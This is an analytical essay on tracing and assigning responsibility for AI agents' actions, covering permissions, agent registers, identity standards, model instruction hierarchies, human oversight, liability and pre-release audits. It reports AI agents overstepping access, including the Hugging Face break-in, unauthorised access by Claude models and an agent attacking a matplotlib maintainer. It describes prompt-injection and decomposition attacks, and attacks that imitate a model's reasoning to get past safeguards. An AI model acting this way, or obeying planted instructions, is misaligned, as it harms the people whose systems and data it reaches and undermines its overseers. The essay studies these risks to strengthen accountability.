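Norm Hardy described a now-classic problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also held the company's billing records. Users could choose which file the compiler wrote its output to, and one user chose the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

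An AI agent is unusually easy to trick into misusing its authority, because its instructions and the material it works on both arrive as text. Suppose a supplier's email to Okafor contains a hidden instruction for any AI that reads it to forward her recent invoices. If her agent obeys, its token is valid, the chain of delegation leads back to her and the log is accurate, yet she never asked it to forward the invoices. To find out what happened, an inspector needs the text the agent had read as well as its permissions.

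Hardy's remedy was to tie each permission to the request it came with, so that the compiler would use the user's own permission for the user's file. Sweeney's draft borrows from this tradition by having a server use passwords on the agents' behalf for named operations, so that agents never hold the passwords themselves. A misled agent therefore cannot give the passwords away, but it can still do anything within its scope, which is a good reason to keep the scope small.

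Scopes are often far too coarse to limit an agent's access narrowly. Many services offer scopes such as "access to Google Drive", whereas Sweeney wants permissions as precise as reading one file in one folder until a stated time. A newer OAuth extension can express permissions that precise, but they still don't specify the purpose. An agent that may read a customer's file to answer a complaint can also read it to work out what else to sell her.

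South describes systems that use AI to turn a plain request, such as "book my travel for the conference", into exact permissions. The user approves the request and the software enforces the permissions. If the translation is wrong, the system enforces something the user did not approve. A Google payments protocol keeps better evidence by having the user sign the original instruction and then the actual basket of goods, so a later reader can compare the two. But when the user authorises a task in advance, the agent can sign for the basket itself if the purchase meets the user's conditions.

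Several permitted steps can also together produce a result that nobody approved. For example, one agent may be allowed to read an anonymous staff survey, and another to read a staff list with ages, job titles and offices. A third agent that combines the two can work out who complained about the boss. Tallam, who works for a company that sells AI systems to businesses, describes an attack that breaks a legitimate request into steps that are each harmless alone but together violate security policy. The attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

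The running total solves this problem for money, but nobody has an equally simple method for information. One promising approach records which results depend on which sources and applies the rules to the combination. Tallam reports that such a system raised compliance with company policies from 48% to 93% across several leading models. However, someone still has to anticipate the dangerous combination and write a rule against it.

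### Agent registers

A token identifies an agent for a few minutes. An inspector who wants to find out months later why the agent existed needs a register. This is a list of an organisation's agents that gives at least an owner, a purpose, permissions and an expiry date for each. The entry for Okafor's purchasing agent might read: "Owner: Dana Okafor. Purpose: buying travel and stationery for the sales department. Permissions: up to $2,000. Expires: 30 June."

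The owner field matters most when an agent's owner leaves the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of agents that keep carrying out an instruction long after the person who gave it has left, and they want a named person responsible for every standing instruction. If Okafor resigns in April, the company can shut down her agent or give it to someone else, who then has to answer for it. South would connect the register to the software that already opens and closes employees' accounts. He recommends deleting a retired agent's identity as well as cancelling its tokens, since an intruder could later use a leftover registration to get in.

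This model does not work well for agents that live for only a few seconds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) notes that agents increasingly create short-lived helpers for single tasks, which makes permanent credentials impractical. A company could register the parent agent and the kinds of helper it may create, then use the log to identify each helper.

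In 2026, guidance from China's internet regulator called for a more public system, a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, how it runs, what it can do and whether it has passed compliance checks. Those details would help someone harmed by an agent find its developer, but that person would also need to know who was running it.

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of unregistered agents, and many of the available figures come from companies that sell software for finding them. Other evidence shows how agents escape registration, but not how many do. NIST says that agents running on employees' own machines make a central list hard to keep. According to South, a widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools has a sign-up method that lets any program register itself automatically, which creates large numbers of clients with no link to a real developer or organisation.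 The University of Cambridge's index of agents includes at least six that imitate human browsing in ways that get past websites' bot defences. Outsiders who wanted to know who operated the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer had no register to consult. Casper and Mindermann count OpenClaw, the program behind that agent, and its offshoots among the fastest-growing open-source projects ever.

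Some developers now make their agents identifiable to the websites they visit. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that a site can confirm they came from that agent. The signature identifies OpenAI, which would have to check its own records to find the user. This limit may be sensible, because an identifier that revealed the user to every website would also let those sites track her across the internet. South suggests cryptographic methods that would let an agent prove it has permission to do something without revealing whom it works for. An inspector would then need a lawful way to find out who that is.

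### Standards in progress

Three bodies are doing much of the work on common rules, and none has finished. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has published a summary of the comments on the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for AI). It is still inviting comments, and a draft project description will follow.

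The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains OAuth, and the charter of its OAuth working group, *Web Authorization Protocol*, now covers agents that act for users, including across several organisations. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft adopted by a neighbouring group, explains how to use existing standards for agents instead of inventing new ones. Sweeney counts several dozen other drafts by individuals, including his own. In another, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) complains that the existing standards offer no consistent way to represent an agent acting for someone. One participant said in June, "There's too much for one person to read" (IETF, *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03*, 2026). Two others, who signed themselves Mirja and Henk, have proposed a separate working group on tracing what agents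 do with delegated authority.

The OpenID Foundation, which published South's white paper, has a group devoted to AI and identity, the *Artificial Intelligence Identity Management Community Group*, but it leaves writing protocols to others. One of the foundation's working groups approved two drafts in June 2026, including the one for payments that need a manager's approval. The foundation is also developing a way to state that one party acts on another's behalf, according to its *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI*.

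A company can already trace its own agents using existing standards. In October 2025, South judged that these standards worked for an agent using several tools inside one organisation, but fell short when agents crossed company boundaries or recruited other agents. Sweeney's July 2026 list of gaps suggests that this is still roughly true. One standard due for publication carries identities from one organisation to the next, but according to Sweeney it doesn't limit what each agent along the way may do.

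### Whose instructions a model should follow

Tokens and registers restrict an agent from the outside. Developers also train models to give some people's instructions more weight than others', and several have published the order of priority.

OpenAI's Model Spec, as it stood in late 2025, sets out a "chain of command" that starts with root rules nobody can override. OpenAI's other instructions come next, then those of the developer who built the product, then the user's. Text the model finds in a web page, a document or a tool's output has no authority by default, so the model should treat the hidden line in the supplier's email as information about the email.

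Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly ranks Anthropic first, then the businesses that build on Claude, then users. This order is looser than OpenAI's because users keep some protections that a business cannot remove, and Claude may refuse if Anthropic asks for something seriously unethical. When one Claude directs others, the constitution gives it the role of a business or user towards them, but what they send back counts only as information. A helper agent that has read something malicious should therefore be unable to give orders to the agent above it.

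Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. As Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise it, models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. The ban on expanding scope repeats the intersection rule, which the model is expected to apply to itself. The draft puts human control above finishing the task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (THE Journal, September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

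These documents help an inspector because they state what should have happened. If a model obeyed a web page over its user, anyone can see that it broke the published rule. They are much weaker as a safeguard, since a model learns the order of priority from training and can get it wrong. Tallam cites a 2026 experiment by Debenedetti and colleagues, in which attackers wrote text that imitated a model's own reasoning and got harmful requests through 60% of the time. The model apparently identified the source of the text partly by its style. A payment server that checks a signed token does not rely on style, so important limits should be in the token as well as in the training.

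### Insiders at the top of the chain

All the published orders of authority put the developer at or near the top, so tracing authority back to a person requires knowing who inside the company gave the instructions. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions at about 3:15 a.m., bypassing the company's review process. It promised tighter checks and began publishing the instructions, but it did not publicly name the person responsible. People outside xAI noticed the change within hours because Grok's replies were public. A senior employee who used a more capable model privately, for instance to gather compromising material on a regulator, would leave no such evidence outside the company.

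*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a few leaders could get exclusive access to the most powerful models, or build a hidden loyalty to themselves into them. It recommends, among other measures, security strong enough to stop unauthorised use of models without safeguards, even by senior executives.

Logging senior insiders' own use of powerful models would help enforce that recommendation. The log would cover what executives and administrators ask the models to do, any change they make to a model's standing instructions or training, and every use of a version without the usual refusals. It would be kept in tamper-evident storage that none of these insiders controls. Someone who does not report to them, such as a board committee or an outside auditor, would read a sample of the log and anything an automated filter flagged. Banks already monitor their traders'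 messages for similar reasons.

Executives would object that their conversations with a model include legal advice, staff problems and acquisition plans. That is a good reason to restrict who may read the log, but it hardly justifies having no log, since investigators can already obtain the same people's emails. A more serious problem is that the people under scrutiny may appoint the reviewers, run the servers and choose the model that does the filtering. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee, but an ordinary employee presumably cannot read the chief executive's conversations with a model, so the promise would have to be extended to cover those conversations.

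A log of requests would also not show whether someone had trained the model to be secretly loyal to them, because the model could then serve that person without any suspicious request. The log therefore has to include changes to training. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, but the constitution applies only to the company's mainstream models and not to some that it trains for specialised uses. An insider with a copy of the weights could remove the refusals and run the model on other machines, where nothing would be logged. In that case, a record of who copied the weights would be useful.

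## Who answers when an AI decision does harm

Tracing an agent's authority leads back to whoever granted it, but that person may have had no say in how the developer built the model and no time to check its work. Naming a responsible person in advance works only if that person has real power over the decision.

### An owner, a challenger and someone who can overrule

The decision owner is the identifiable person who has authority to take a decision and must later explain it. Suppose a hospital plans to let an AI system decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. The medical director owns that decision if she can postpone the launch or switch the system off, but someone else owns it if she can only sign a form that the IT department sends her. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether a decision owner's order to stop a system would hold if competitors carried on.

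The owner also needs a challenger who gains nothing from approval. Paying the two separately achieves little if they report to the same manager. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to NASA, where a separate team, with its own managers and budget, checks software whose failure could endanger astronauts. Challengers also need protection from the people they criticise. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter about one of the bank's senior appointments.

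A board, a regulator or another outside body has to sit above them both, with the power to overrule the owner. Its effect depends partly on when the owner learns that it will ask questions. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed experiments on people who had to justify their judgements. They found that people thought more self-critically mainly when they knew in advance that they would face a well-informed audience that cared how they had decided, and could not guess its opinion. People who knew what the audience wanted tended to move towards it, and people who had already committed themselves looked for ways to defend their choice. A safety executive who knows that the chief executive wants to launch in March is therefore likely to find reasons to do so.

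### Bank managers and company accounts

Britain assigns responsibility at its banks in advance through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The regime took effect in March 2016, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) says that confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis.

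A senior manager needs a regulator's approval to take the job and has a written statement of what they are responsible for. The firm also keeps a map of how these responsibilities fit together. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can see which manager was responsible for that area, and can penalise them if the regulator shows they did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The Bank of England's *Strengthening accountability* explains that, below senior managers, firms must certify every year that key risk-taking employees are fit for their roles, and must exchange references about past conduct when they hire.

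The case most relevant to AI is the bank TSB's move of its customers' accounts to a new computer platform in April 2018. A sister company ran the platform, and many customers could not get into their accounts after the move. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had not made sure that the sister company was ready. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022 and Abarca £81,620 in 2023. An executive who installs an AI system without checking its developer's assurances is in much the same position as Abarca was.

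About 95% of firms surveyed by the Prudential Regulation Authority (2020), which supervises banks and insurers, said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. The survey covered 120 firms, less than a tenth of those regulated (Reid, *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*). These firms were also giving their own supervisor their opinion of its rules. The FCA's 2019 review found, more narrowly and more believably, that senior managers had become clear about what accountability meant for them. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the 2020 evaluation also found some unintended effects, including a lack of diversity in recruitment. After ten years, the government has chosen to trim the regime but keep its core. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) eased several rules, including those on responsibility statements and maps, with most changes taking effect in April.

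The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that they have read the report, know of no material falsehood in it and have assessed the controls behind it. Knowingly certifying a false report can bring ten years in prison, and doing so wilfully can bring twenty.

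*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies did less to improve their reported profits through accounting estimates and more through real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward, which an auditor can hardly object to. The Act changed many things at once, so the shift cannot be attributed entirely to the requirement that executives certify their accounts. But an executive at an AI company who had to certify a safety report could similarly run fewer tests and still sign an accurate report.

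Convictions are also hard to get, because prosecutors have to prove what the executive knew. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth and the first chief executive charged under the Act, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. The British test depends on what a manager in that position should reasonably have done. It suits AI better, since executives can almost always say truthfully that they did not fully understand the model.

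### Who can overrule Anthropic's management

At a frontier developer, the board is best placed to overrule an executive, so it matters who chooses the directors. Anthropic had to describe its arrangements for choosing them in detail before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The table draws on Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

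| Who | What they control | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with five trustees' seats | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No vote on other shareholder matters |
| The seven co-founders, through one special share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors | Ends once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days |
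| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of the same vote | Can decide the outcome only if the founders cannot agree among themselves |
| Employees, through a separate class of share | Votes on certain limited matters | No vote on anything else |

If Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to release a model that the trustees consider too dangerous, they cannot forbid it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They can replace directors, who can then overrule or dismiss him, but the model may be released before that happens. The board is also close to the people it would be overruling, since Amodei is a director and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board.

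A vacancy can weaken the trust's majority. In October, before the listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, reported that the trust could fill four of the seven board seats. One of the four was empty, so the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

The trustees do meet the condition about pay, since Anthropic requires them to have no financial interest in the company. In late October they were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule them. Fortune (2026) reported that before the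 listing, a large enough majority of investors could terminate the trust. The trust's designers had written in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the required majority would grow over time. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot read all the terms on which the trustees hold their power to replace most of Anthropic's board.

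OpenAI's arrangement has a more direct check. An October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general gave a safety committee of the company's controlling non-profit the power to halt a release, even one the company's own risk thresholds allowed. At the time, most of the non-profit's directors also sat on the company's board.

### Scapegoats

An organisation that has named one person to answer for a decision can blame that person and carry on. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge for more than $2.5 billion, in an agreement that attributed the deception of the regulator to two of its technical pilots. Prosecutors then charged one of them, Mark Forkner, whose lawyers called him a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in 2022, and no Boeing executive stood trial.

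Forkner was named as the responsible person only after the crashes, when everyone had a reason to want someone to name. A decision owner takes on the role before any harm occurs and has the seniority to refuse, and the record of the decision includes what other people told them. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a complex failure cannot always be traced to one person. The company should also pay. TSB's fine was almost 600 times Abarca's, so naming him hardly spared the bank from punishment.

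These answers work for executives but much less well for people near the bottom of an organisation, who can be held responsible for a machine they have no control over. Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in an automated system the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her main cases are the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

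In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software did not correctly predict her path, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking for such tests. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault because she had been streaming a television programme on her phone, but Uber had given her the tedious job of watching a car that rarely required her to intervene.

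### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Companies that use AI for serious decisions often promise that a person reviews each one. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested how well such reviews work. In the study, 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

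If a hospital's AI system made 300 mistakes in 10,000 cases, and its reviewers did as well as the best group in that experiment, they would correct 138 mistakes and miss 162. The hospital could still truthfully say that a doctor had checked every case. Reviewers can also add mistakes, since the experienced radiologists departed from about 18% of the correct suggestions.

Mistakes become harder to notice as they become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading an AI system's reasons is a different task from scanning images, but a reviewer who has approved 500 good decisions in a row has a similar problem noticing a bad one.

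Review works best when the reviewer has information the system lacks. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination helped where people alone beat the AI and hurt where the AI was better. AI has improved a lot since those experiments, so fewer reviewers can now add much by repeating its work. But a nurse who can see that a patient has turned grey still has information the system may lack.

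The design of the task also affects how often people follow wrong AI advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ways of showing AI advice to 199 people. Those who had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it followed wrong advice less often than those who immediately got the advice with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, so a company that chooses software by what its staff like will probably choose a design that makes them more likely to follow wrong advice. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer such errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance.

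Cockburn (2026), in *Accountability Is A Design Property*, objects to companies using a "human-in-the-loop" to "launder accountability". His test is whether the person could competently, reliably and authoritatively have changed the outcome. That requires time, training, permission to refuse and the ability to see what the system is doing. An employer can check much of this by planting known mistakes among the real cases and measuring the share a reviewer catches, which is better evidence of oversight than the reviewer's signature. Airports test their screeners this way by inserting images of fake weapons into their scanners.

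Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers part of this list. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

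These duties start on the same delayed dates as the Act's logging rules, the first in December 2027. Article 14 clearly gives overseers the power to refuse, but it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. A radiologist who knows about automation bias can still accept a wrong suggestion.

### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Adding reviewers does not always help, because each may leave the problem to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In an experiment reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), students heard over an intercom someone apparently having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% reported it before the voice was cut off, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening.

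*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) looked for the same effect in AI agents. The agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27, which brought the average cost across all 100 to at least $1,445. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to sacrifice one.

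The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders who could not message one another. They ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. The single agent's programs caught more cases with every model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview (the most capable of the five), 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

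Another model then read the transcripts to see whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, found that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Differences in these three steps accounted for most of the gap. The table gives averages across the models.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team | Share of the gain that the three steps explain |
|---|---|---|
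| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the coders, but was responsible for the whole system and could change any file in it. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system did not close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's work. This is also the most useful result for human organisations, though it comes from software. Having a lead alone gave uneven results across models. The most reliable approach combined the lead with a document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The document seems to have made each coder more cautious within its own part.

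In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. An operator therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from the team's results on another task. The combination again worked best, although the Opus 4.6 team was still 8 points behind the single agent. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the results here and was consistently linked to them only for Opus 4.7. In a third set of tests, on consulting proposals, giving a team running Opus 4.1 an independent ethics lead raised its ethics score above the single agent's.

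Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. An AI safety lead cannot lose its job or pay compensation, so the person who set up the team still has to answer for what the team does.

### What the law says about blame

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the maintainer of matplotlib had found the operator of the agent that attacked him and sued in California, the operator could not have used that defence. Other defences remain, including that the defendant did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it or shares the fault with someone else. The claimant must also still prove the rest of the case.

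The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, goes further for certain kinds of harm. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes a manufacturer liable for damage from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after the sale. Andreas Matthias's lift, which learned to leave an executive waiting, could therefore count as defective even though its maker did not choose the settings it learned.

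Claimants against AI companies usually lack the evidence they need because the company holds it. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The claimant normally still has to prove the damage and that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

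A company can disclose only what it has, which may tempt some to keep fewer logs. Cockburn suggests that regulators count missing evidence against the operator. The directive also leaves out many harms that AI decisions cause. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for work. A person whom a hiring system wrongly rejects has to seek compensation under other laws, and so does a company whose systems an AI agent has broken into. The European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

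Courts can also apply old rules to AI without much trouble. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply for the discount after travelling. This contradicted another page on the website, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and a chatbot's wrong answer about fares is an easy case because the airline had provided the chatbot to answer such questions.

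### The dispute over the Hugging Face incident

A harder case arose in 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, wrote in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) that the immediate lesson was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". The panel was more worried about misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In its view, current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

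Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reply that the system "did exactly what it was built to do". They argue that OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They object to phrases in the panel's full brief such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" (Artifactory stores software packages), because these phrases leave out OpenAI. They also reject treating the agents' written messages as evidence of motives. They consider ordinary liability for corporate misconduct reason enough to act, without any disputed theory about losing control of AI. The panel's brief had called liability an established tool but warned of difficult questions about causation, what counts as reasonable care and losses too large for one firm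 to cover.

The two sides disagree about the cause, but both accounts leave people at OpenAI responsible. If the network was badly secured, somebody at OpenAI approved it. If training had produced agents that would break rules to reach a goal, somebody approved the training and then ran those agents where they could reach the internet. Misalignment would not make the agents responsible under either account, and AB 316 would stop OpenAI from arguing in a Californian court that it did.

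The explanation matters more for the remedy. Tucker and colleagues are right about the missing company, but better security alone would leave the training unchanged, and the next agents might find another way out. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. These incidents fit both accounts, because the two companies could be training their models in similar ways or could both have been careless about where they tested them.

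The explanation would also affect a lawsuit, since AB 316 still lets a company argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. OpenAI could make that argument more easily about the first intrusion than about anything that happened after May, when its engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic. A court would want to know which of them saw it, whom they told and who had the power to stop the evaluations.

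## Outside examination before a model is released

A court has to wait until after the break-in to ask who had the power to stop OpenAI's evaluations. Outsiders who examine a model before its release can find a problem while the developer can still fix it, or delay or cancel the launch. Their findings depend on how much the developer lets them see and for how long, and whether those findings change anything depends on who has to act on them.

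### Four arrangements

Most outside examination today is contracted testing. A developer invites a specialist organisation to test an unreleased model, usually by sending it questions over the internet and reading the answers. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues reported that testers rarely got more than a few weeks and often got only days. Some developers switched without warning to a weaker version of the model when their servers were busy, or updated the model halfway through testing, which invalidated the earlier results. Testers may publish only what their contract allows, and outsiders can seldom read that contract.

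Albert Ziegler leads a team at the security company XBOW that tests unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report of a CNBC story, says he believes testers can find risks the developer missed and force the developer to make an informed decision, but have no veto.

An external auditor examines the company as well as the model. The auditor checks the developer's claims against its documents, records and staff interviews, and reports the results against stated criteria. Hardly anyone does this for frontier AI yet. METR is one of the best-known evaluators, but in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it says it never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

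Embedded evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. Government testers work for public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| | Contracted testers | External auditors | Embedded evaluators | Government testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | Mostly the model's answers, sometimes its written reasoning or a version without refusals | The model, plus documents, records and interviews | Internal tools, staff and work in progress | The model, sometimes with deeper access than private testers get |
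| When | The last days or weeks before launch | From a few weeks to several years | Continuously, including during training | Before launch, if the developer agrees |
| Who pays | The developer or donors | Usually the developer | The developer or donors | Taxpayers |
| What they may publish | Whatever the contract allows | A report, with sensitive parts removed | Their own findings, subject to some redactions | Whatever the government chooses |
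| Can they stop a release? | No | No | No | Not in Britain or the United States |

In China, by contrast, the internet regulator requires safety evaluations before release and approves models, as Matt Petit explains in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*. The regulator also checks whether a model is politically acceptable, which shows that a government can use the power to block a release for purposes other than safety.

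The British institute is the largest of the specialist bodies. Brundage and colleagues estimated that it had more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year, compared with 21 to 50 people at the private evaluator METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, also private. They estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on examining frontier models from outside. The institute has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, with better access than most private testers get, and publishes more about its methods and results than other governments do. Because it is publicly funded, it doesn't rely on developers for income, but it still depends on them for access, and a developer that disliked its findings could give it less access to the next model.

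### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion even though one took three weeks and the other three years. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels so that readers would know what an audit could have missed. A level describes how confident the auditor can be, not how safe the company is, so an auditor working at a high level could confidently conclude that a company's safeguards are poor.

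A **Level 1** audit gives limited assurance. Over a few weeks or months, auditors question several versions of one model from outside (black-box access). They can read the model's written reasoning and switch its safety filters on and off. The company also gives them an organisation chart and written statements about the model's training. The auditors should notice dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. They would miss abilities that take skill to uncover, as well as anything the company hid, because they largely accept its statements without checking them.

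**Level 2** audits provide moderate assurance. Auditors spend at least several months and get partial (grey-box) access to the model's inner workings. They read unredacted safety cases, samples of training logs and reports of past incidents, and interview staff in several departments. They examine the company's decision records, repeat some of its tests, and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. This should expose sloppiness and selective reporting, but a careful fraud or a secret training run could go undetected.

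At **Level 3 (high assurance)**, the lead auditor stays for years and has white-box access to the weights and training data of every model. The auditors may look into any system or decision and can review major decisions as the company makes them. Someone other than the company must pay them. They should catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party would still refuse to rely on this level when the stakes were extremely high.

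At **Level 4, very high assurance**, several independently chosen teams carry out unannounced inspections, and specialists check the computer chips for tampering. This is meant to work even against a rich company determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it with the verification of arms control treaties, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other.

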